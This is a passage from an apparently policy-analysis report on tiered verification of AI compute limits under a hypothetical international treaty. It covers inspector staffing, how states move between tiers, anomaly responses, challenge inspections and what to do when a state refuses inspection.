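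The gap at 1 million may also close. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters, compiled in 2025, includes projects of more than a million H100-equivalents in France, India, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, with completion dates between 2027 and 2030. These estimates are rough and developers may cancel some projects, but if two or three go ahead, the upper tier will include countries other than the United States and China.

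More lines between tiers also mean more disputed cases. Suppose 60 states have between 100 and 10 million H100-equivalents, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 12 have 1,000 to 10,000 and another 12 have 10,000 to 100,000. Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites should mostly be within a factor of 1.4. If national estimates were as accurate, one line would leave about 3 or 4 states too close to it to classify, two lines would leave about 7, and four would leave about 14.

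Some revisions are larger than that. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's data centre in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. It made the cut because it had revised its view of which chips were inside, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed. China would stay in the top tier either way, but a similar correction could move a smaller country down a tier even though its stock of chips hadn't changed.

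### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest real attempt to sort countries into tiers with compute limits was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a US export control issued in January 2025 and commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted how many advanced chips countries could buy but did not set up inspections of their governments.

BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes three groups. A set of allies could import chips without a licence. Countries under a US arms embargo would normally be refused a licence. Every other country had a fixed allocation, after which BIS would deny further licences. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) counts 18 allies in the first group, all aligned with Washington on China. The group with fixed allocations had about 150 countries, according to Brookings'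 *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the allocation as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 49,874 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that Switzerland and Saudi Arabia had the same cap. For comparison, Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in 2024 alone (Euronews, 2025).

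The cap was a poor measure of how much compute a country would end up with. Rhodium Group notes that less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20 didn't count toward it. A country could therefore have bought 213,000 H20s, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s, without using any of its allocation. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has that many H20s.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that companies BIS had approved as "validated end users" had their own allocations, which didn't count against the host country either. Some of these companies could place up to 7% of their controlled chips in any one middle-group country. For a company with 485,000 chips, that would be about 34,000.

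Governments objected mainly to the group they were placed in. The rule put 10 EU members in the favoured group and 17 in the middle one, and the European Commission publicly expressed concern (Notes from Poland, *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries*, 2025). Members of the European Parliament argued that the grouping divided the EU's single market (European Parliament, *US export controls of AI chips*, 2025).

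On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as one reason that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

Tiers save work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that if the United States replaced the rule with separate deals, it would not have enough staff to handle the resulting dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. An inspectorate that negotiated separate terms with every state would have the same problem.

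The Commerce Department later considered grading purchases by size. A draft rule, described in a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2026), would have required government assurances from foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips. For 200,000 or more, the conditions could have included security guarantees or investment in US data centres. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* reports that orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had a simpler process. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

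The dispute over the Diffusion Rule suggests that governments will oppose a boundary that separates them from their neighbours and trading partners. A treaty that used the rule's cap of 49,874 H100-equivalents as a tier line would immediately have this problem. Norway's known site is just above the cap and Australia's is just below it, although the two differ by only 9%, well within Epoch AI's margin of error.

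The rule is a much weaker guide to how states would behave under a treaty. It sorted countries by their relations with the United States and exempted the United States itself, but a tiered treaty would put the United States in the most closely inspected tier. Governments would probably argue to be moved down instead of up, because a lower tier would mean fewer inspections, while a lower group under the rule was allowed fewer chips. The United States also never enforced the country caps, so nobody knows how many countries would have stayed just below their cap or found a way around it.

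### How many inspectors

Filling one post round the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time inspector averages about 34 hours a week after holidays, illness and training. If inspectors work in pairs, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, each site needs about ten people. Epoch AI's August 2026 directory covers 75 sites, so staffing all of them would take about 750.

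The table compares this with other arrangements. For visits, it assumes each inspector spends 150 days a year at sites. A full visit takes 75 inspector-days, the earlier estimate for checking 300 chips, and a short one takes 10.

| Arrangement | Inspectors |
|---|---|
| Residents at 75 sites (Epoch AI's directory, August 2026) | 750 |
| Residents at 391 sites (Xie and colleagues' AI data centres for 2030) | 3,910 |
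| Residents at one site in each of the 193 UN members | 1,930 |
| Four full visits a year to each of 40 sites | 80 |
| One short visit a year to each of 120 states | 8 |

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, enough to keep resident inspectors at ten sites. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. Four visits a year to 40 data centres would be 160 visits, so an agency much smaller than the IAEA could manage them. Residents account for nearly all the staff, and their number depends on how many large sites there are, not on how many tiers the treaty has. Moving one site from residents to quarterly visits would reduce the staff needed by about eight people.

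Money is a smaller obstacle than recruitment. At current IAEA and OPCW pay, 750 people would cost $60 million to $98 million a year. At $500,000 each, the low end of the range for senior AI engineers, they would cost $375 million. Even that would be less than 0.1% of the capital cost of the sites Epoch AI covered in September 2026, which was about $500 billion according to its data as republished by Globaia. But if the inspectorate copied the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, it would have to hire about 107 people a year, more than the OPCW's entire inspection staff.

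It wouldn't need 750 machine-learning engineers, though, because most of the residents' work is checking serial numbers, seals, repairs and cables, which people with a technical background could learn. A smaller group of specialists could travel between sites or examine computing records from a central office.

### Two complaints about fairness

Tiers based on capacity are likely to draw complaints of discrimination. The Diplomat argued that the Diffusion Rule implied a world order in which a small group of countries dominates the rest. Nuclear safeguards create a similar division by exempting the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

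A compute ladder would reverse this by putting the heaviest duties on the strongest states. It could still seem unfair to a country like India, which would face more intrusive inspections as its industry grew, even though American companies had built theirs without being inspected. The United States and China might object too, because they would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres while most other states only had to file a form.

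The opposite complaint is that uniform duties burden states that pose little risk. Ten resident inspectors would cost $0.8 million to $1.3 million a year at current IAEA and OPCW pay. For a state with 500 H100s, worth about $15 million, that would be 5–9% of the chips' value each year. For the Abilene site, which Epoch AI estimates cost $31 billion, it would be about 0.003%. Under a uniform rule, most of the money for inspectors would go to the places with the least to find.

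The complaint about burden is stronger for resident inspectors and monitoring hardware, which are expensive. It is weak for declarations and occasional short visits, since eight inspectors could visit each of 120 states once a year. A treaty could therefore require every member to file declarations and admit inspectors on request, and use tiers only for the more expensive measures. The same formula for assigning tiers should apply to every state, including allies of the great powers.

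States with equal duties wouldn't necessarily have equal influence. Scher and colleagues' single-threshold scheme treats facilities alike, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that governs it. Small states might care more about having a say in where thresholds are set than about which tier they start in.

### Why three tiers fit best

The confidence results reduce the five tiers to roughly three. States in tiers 1 and 2 differ only in whether they accept remote sensing, but satellites can observe both without permission. States in tiers 4 and 5 differ only in whether they accept monitoring hardware. A state with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run in less than a month, and for very short runs the hardware raised detection on the weakest path from 24% to 72%. So a state with enough compute to need resident inspectors probably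 needs the hardware too.

That leaves one tier with declarations and remote sensing, a second that also accepts visits, and a third that accepts every measure. The known data fit these tiers fairly well. The top tier would have the United States, China, Malaysia and perhaps a few others, the middle tier would include Norway and Australia, and well over a hundred states would probably be in the bottom tier.

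Within each tier, the inspectorate should assign staff by site. A top-tier state would have resident inspectors at its largest data centres and periodic visits to its smaller ones. Malaysia, for example, might have ten residents in Johor Bahru and very few inspectors anywhere else. If all 75 sites in Epoch AI's directory had residents, the inspectorate would need about 840 people in total, including 80 for quarterly visits to 40 other sites and 8 for short visits to bottom-tier states.

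The middle tier is the weakest part of this scheme. With four random visits a year, there would be a 47% chance that at least one fell within a 58-day run at Norway's site. Monthly visits would raise that to 85%. But if inspectors recognised a forbidden run only one time in five, monthly visits would catch just 17% of such runs, or 32% if each further visit during a run gave inspectors a fresh chance to recognise it. A treaty should therefore also require middle-tier states to hand over cloud companies' billing records and power data, which Ansari considers usable now.

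A two-tier scheme would be nearly as good as a three-tier one if its threshold were 100,000 and the lower tier included visits, with larger sites visited more often. It would have one fewer threshold, and the extra visits to small states would cost little. The choice then depends mostly on whether those states would rather avoid routine visits or avoid a separate category.

The case for three tiers also depends on the training limit. At 10^25 FLOP, the two lines would fall to about 500 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Norway and Australia in the top tier. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, they would fall to about 50 and 1,000. Almost every state with a serious AI data centre would be in the top tier, so a single line would make more sense.

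## Moving states between tiers and handling anomalies

A state's compute can grow much faster than treaty paperwork gets processed. Suppose Drenova, an invented state in the bottom tier, has 2,000 H100-equivalents and decides to build a campus for another 298,000. Under the three-tier scheme, with thresholds at 5,000 and 100,000, it would have to accept every rung of verification once the campus was running.

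### When one campus crosses both lines

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so this timeline allows 24 months for the first hall. Epoch AI says large sites usually open in stages, and it assumes about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Drenova's campus has four equal halls and opens one every three months.

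| Date | Event | H100-equivalents installed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Drenova approves the campus | 2,000 | Bottom |
| July 2027 | Builders clear the land | 2,000 | Bottom |
| October 2028 | Suppliers deliver the first chips | 2,000 | Bottom |
| 1 January 2029 | First hall opens | 76,500 | Middle |
| 31 March 2029 | Declaration for 2028 falls due | 76,500 | Middle |
| 1 April 2029 | Second hall opens | 151,000 | Top |
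| 1 July 2029 | Third hall opens | 225,500 | Top |
| 1 October 2029 | Fourth hall opens | 300,000 | Top |
| 31 March 2030 | Declaration for 2029 falls due | 300,000 | Top |

The deadlines follow the chemical treaty's timetable for declaring past activity. Drenova's declaration for 2028 would truthfully report 2,000 H100-equivalents, one day before the second hall took the country into the top tier. The next declaration, a year later, would report all 300,000. By then, the full campus would have had time for 18 forbidden runs since October, because it could perform 10^26 operations, the training limit assumed in the previous section, in about ten days.

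Drenova should therefore notify the inspectorate when it approves the campus. A deadline like the chemical treaty's, which requires advance declarations 60 or 90 days before the year begins, would give only two or three months' notice of the first hall. Inspectors need longer than that. At Votkinsk the Americans waited 19 months for a working X-ray machine, so Drenova and the inspectorate should agree on monitoring equipment while the campus is being built.

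Drenova's tier should change on the day when installed chips take its total past the line, not when it gives notice, because building plans get delayed. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in January 2025. This rule leaves a loophole, since Drenova could store 100,000 chips in a warehouse and install them in a few weeks. Inspectors could close it by counting chips on delivery and sealing them until installation.

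The time a state has to admit inspectors should depend on how soon it could break the limit. A state that has just passed 5,000 H100-equivalents would need 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, so it could safely take four months to arrange a first visit. A state that has just passed 100,000 would need only 29 days. In the top tier, inspectors have to be in place before the operator switches on the chips that take the state over the threshold, which for Drenova means by the end of March 2029.

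Moving down a tier should be harder than moving up. If both happened at 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state that retired old chips before its new ones arrived might go from 104,000 to 96,000 and back to 103,000 within a year. The inspectorate would have to withdraw its resident inspectors and then send them back. If a state could move down only after 12 months below 70,000, this state would stay in the top tier throughout. The drawback is that two states with 85,000 H100-equivalents could have different duties because one of them once had more than 100,000.

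The lower line should also apply to inspectors' counts, not outside estimates. Epoch AI nearly halved its figure for Huawei's site in Wuhu without any evidence that chips had left. Before a state moves down, inspectors should confirm that the missing chips have left the country or been destroyed.

### Moving the lines themselves

The top-tier threshold of 100,000 comes from the earlier warning-time calculation, so it depends on the training limit and on how long governments need to respond. A treaty could keep the threshold fixed, raise it as hardware improves, or let a technical body reset it.

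| Rule | Top-tier line after three years | Who gains | How to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100,000 | States already in the top tier | Stop just below the line |
| Indexed to chip efficiency | 410,000 | States with growing stocks | Inflate the ratings of new chips |
| Reset by a technical body | Whatever the body decides | States with a veto | Block changes or distort the evidence |

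A fixed threshold covers more states each year because newer chips do more work on the same electricity. That suits the United States and China, since their competitors would come under the same checks. States with mid-sized chip stocks would be worse off, and some would stay just below the threshold at 99,000 or buy chips with more memory, which doesn't count toward it.

Indexing the line would spare those states. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, which would raise the line to 410,000 in three years. But a state just below it could then finish a forbidden run in a week, and negotiators chose the original line so that such a run would take a month. Chip makers could also push the index up by advertising very high speeds at low precision.

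The main argument for indexing the threshold is that it keeps the number of top-tier states manageable. But for safety, the threshold should probably fall as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of 100,000 would fall to about 3,700 in three years.

A technical body could weigh both trends. In Scher and colleagues' draft, it could test models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP to see whether the same compute was producing more capable systems. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, open to all members. But the United States or China could veto a lower threshold that was inconvenient for its own companies. A state could also submit deliberately weak models for testing to make algorithmic progress look slow.

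A reasonable compromise is to write the warning-time calculation into the treaty and let the technical body change only the training limit. The boundaries between tiers would then follow automatically from that limit, so states would only have to debate one number.

### Responding to an anomaly

An anomaly is a sign that something may be wrong, such as the 5,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for in Arden's stock balance. The response should begin with the least demanding step that might resolve the anomaly. In the table, the times for queries and challenge inspections come from Scher and colleagues; the other two are illustrative.

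| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The state explains the anomaly | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Extra data | The state hands over more records | 5 days |
| Visit | Inspectors recount chips or test equipment | 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors enter a suspect place, declared or not | 24 hours to grant access |
| Referral | Governments decide on penalties | No fixed limit |

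Baker and colleagues give similar advice on ambiguous findings. They suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the site, activity or employees in doubt, for example by interviewing more staff or re-running more of the work. Operators have a reason to keep good records because such an investigation is a nuisance. If doubts remained, the state could let its own employees, and eventually the inspectors, examine material that automated tests would normally keep confidential.

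The first four steps take at least 16 days, plus the time governments need to approve a challenge inspection. That is fast enough for Arden's missing chips, which would need 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, but too slow for Drenova's campus, which would need ten days. For cases like Drenova's, Baker and colleagues suggest a precautionary pause, in which the state switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

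They would reserve pauses for extreme cases because of the cost. At 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Drenova's campus would draw 213 MW. Epoch AI puts the cost of computing equipment at $26 billion per gigawatt, so the campus's equipment would cost about $5.5 billion. If it lasts four years, each idle day would waste about $3.8 million.

None of these steps should change a state's tier. The tier reflects how much compute the state has, while an anomaly justifies closer inspection of one site for a limited time, perhaps 90 days. If an unexplained alarm could move a state up permanently, its rivals could force inspections on it through accusations, and operators would have a motive to conceal faults. When inspectors find hidden chips, they should add them to the state's total, and the state should move up only if the new total passes the threshold for a higher tier. Governments might still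 impose extra monitoring as a penalty for a proven breach.

### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty's verification annex (reproduced by FAS) requires the head of the OPCW to send a team as soon as possible. But no member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW (2025).

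In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused another member of violations without asking for an inspection. In April 2018, a US-led coalition launched airstrikes on Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

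States are more willing to use the gentler steps. On 23 November, the OPCW's director-general said that some had asked for clarification about an alleged secret stockpile of chlorine weapons in Sudan, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* had already urged Sudan to finish its own investigation. In January 2026, OPCW staff examined undeclared items at a Syrian military base with the new government's agreement (OPCW, 2026). Because that visit followed the fall of the Assad government, it offers little guidance on how to inspect an unwilling state.

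The power to demand an inspection may still deter some violations, but we can't tell how many from a record with no inspections. Scher and colleagues' draft would make challenge inspections even harder to start. Any member could ask for one, but the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. Once approved, an inspection would proceed quickly. During the 24 hours before the team entered, officials from another state could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

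### Automatic triggers

The record of chemical weapons verification supports Andersson Sundén and colleagues' case for automatic triggers, which would let unusual compute readings start a challenge inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. But their proposal does not settle how to calibrate the triggers, and a badly calibrated one could do more harm than good.

If an automated system checked the large state's 40 data centres every week and wrongly flagged a compliant site 1% of the time, it would raise about 21 false alarms a year. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections per state per year, so inspecting every false alarm would use up the quota. Daily checks would produce 146 false alarms a year, and the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.007% to reduce that to one.

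A state could exploit this by causing harmless anomalies on purpose, for instance by switching chips on and off at odd hours, and then starting a forbidden run once inspectors had used up their quota. Publishing the trigger's settings would let the state stay just below them, but keeping them secret would let it claim that its rivals had rigged them. The system would also miss a hidden site that supplied no data.

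Baker and colleagues' advice suggests a more modest role for triggers. A single alarm could automatically start a query and a request for data, which take little effort and don't require any state to make an accusation. A challenge inspection would follow only if two independent kinds of evidence, such as power readings and network traffic, both remained unexplained. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate, both would wrongly flag the same site in the same week about once every five years in the large state, or more often if their false alarms shared a cause. Governments could still cancel an inspection, but only by consensus, so that the accused state couldn't cancel it alone.

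Some anomalies will never have a clear explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to stop a state from building a large violation out of many ambiguous small ones. A treaty might, for example, reduce a state's chip imports slightly for each unresolved discrepancy, though this would also penalize honest states with poor records.

### Introducing the rungs in stages

States would probably not accept all the verification tiers at once. Appendix C of Scher and colleagues' paper describes a possible sequence, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

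| Stage | Main steps | Closest rungs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, start tracking chips and share limited data | Partial declarations |
| 2 | The two exchange yearly confidential reports on major systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs; other states begin voluntary reports | Declarations |
| 3 | The two lead negotiations on limits and test ways to verify chip use | Trials of inspections and monitoring |
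| 4 | The agreement takes effect | All rungs |

Two later stages cover preparing for superintelligence and introducing it safely. The largest holders of compute would go first, which should make the tiers easier for smaller states to accept. But the sequence has no dates or conditions for moving to the next stage, so either country could stop at exchanging reports.

Appendix D sets deadlines for registering existing clusters once the agreement is in force. Each deadline closely matches the time the cluster would need to exceed the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

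| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A few large facilities hold most of the chips, so states would register most chips almost immediately. Inspectors would have to reach the major data centres on the first day to stop owners from removing chips, so states would need to locate the sites and train staff beforehand. The two-year deadline also conflicts with the draft's Article V, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

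### When a state refuses the next rung

Drenova might file every declaration and then refuse resident inspectors when its second hall was ready. The strongest response then would be to withhold chips. Scher and colleagues' draft requires the technical body to approve every transfer, so it could hold back the next shipment until inspectors were in the building. Drenova would have spent about $2.6 billion building a campus that was three-quarters empty.

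A treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding something worse. Without such a rule, inspectors would have to prove that a forbidden run had taken place in a hall they couldn't enter.

If Drenova still refused, other members could suspend its rights under the treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did this to Syria in 2021, according to Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed the restoration of those rights in October 2026, but Syria's government had changed in between, so the suspension may not have led to that outcome. Scher and colleagues also list trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the chips as a last resort. Strikes on a nuclear-armed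 state could start a far worse crisis than the one they were meant to prevent.

A state might also leave the treaty. The draft requires it to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its clusters during that time, but a departing state has little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

Withholding chips would be much less effective against the United States or China. If China refused inspectors and relied on chips from Huawei, the United States could suspend its own obligations, but that would end inspections in both countries. Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries could install off-switches in each other's clusters, though their draft doesn't include this. A simpler precaution is to introduce each new tier in both countries on the same day, so that neither gives access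 before the other does.
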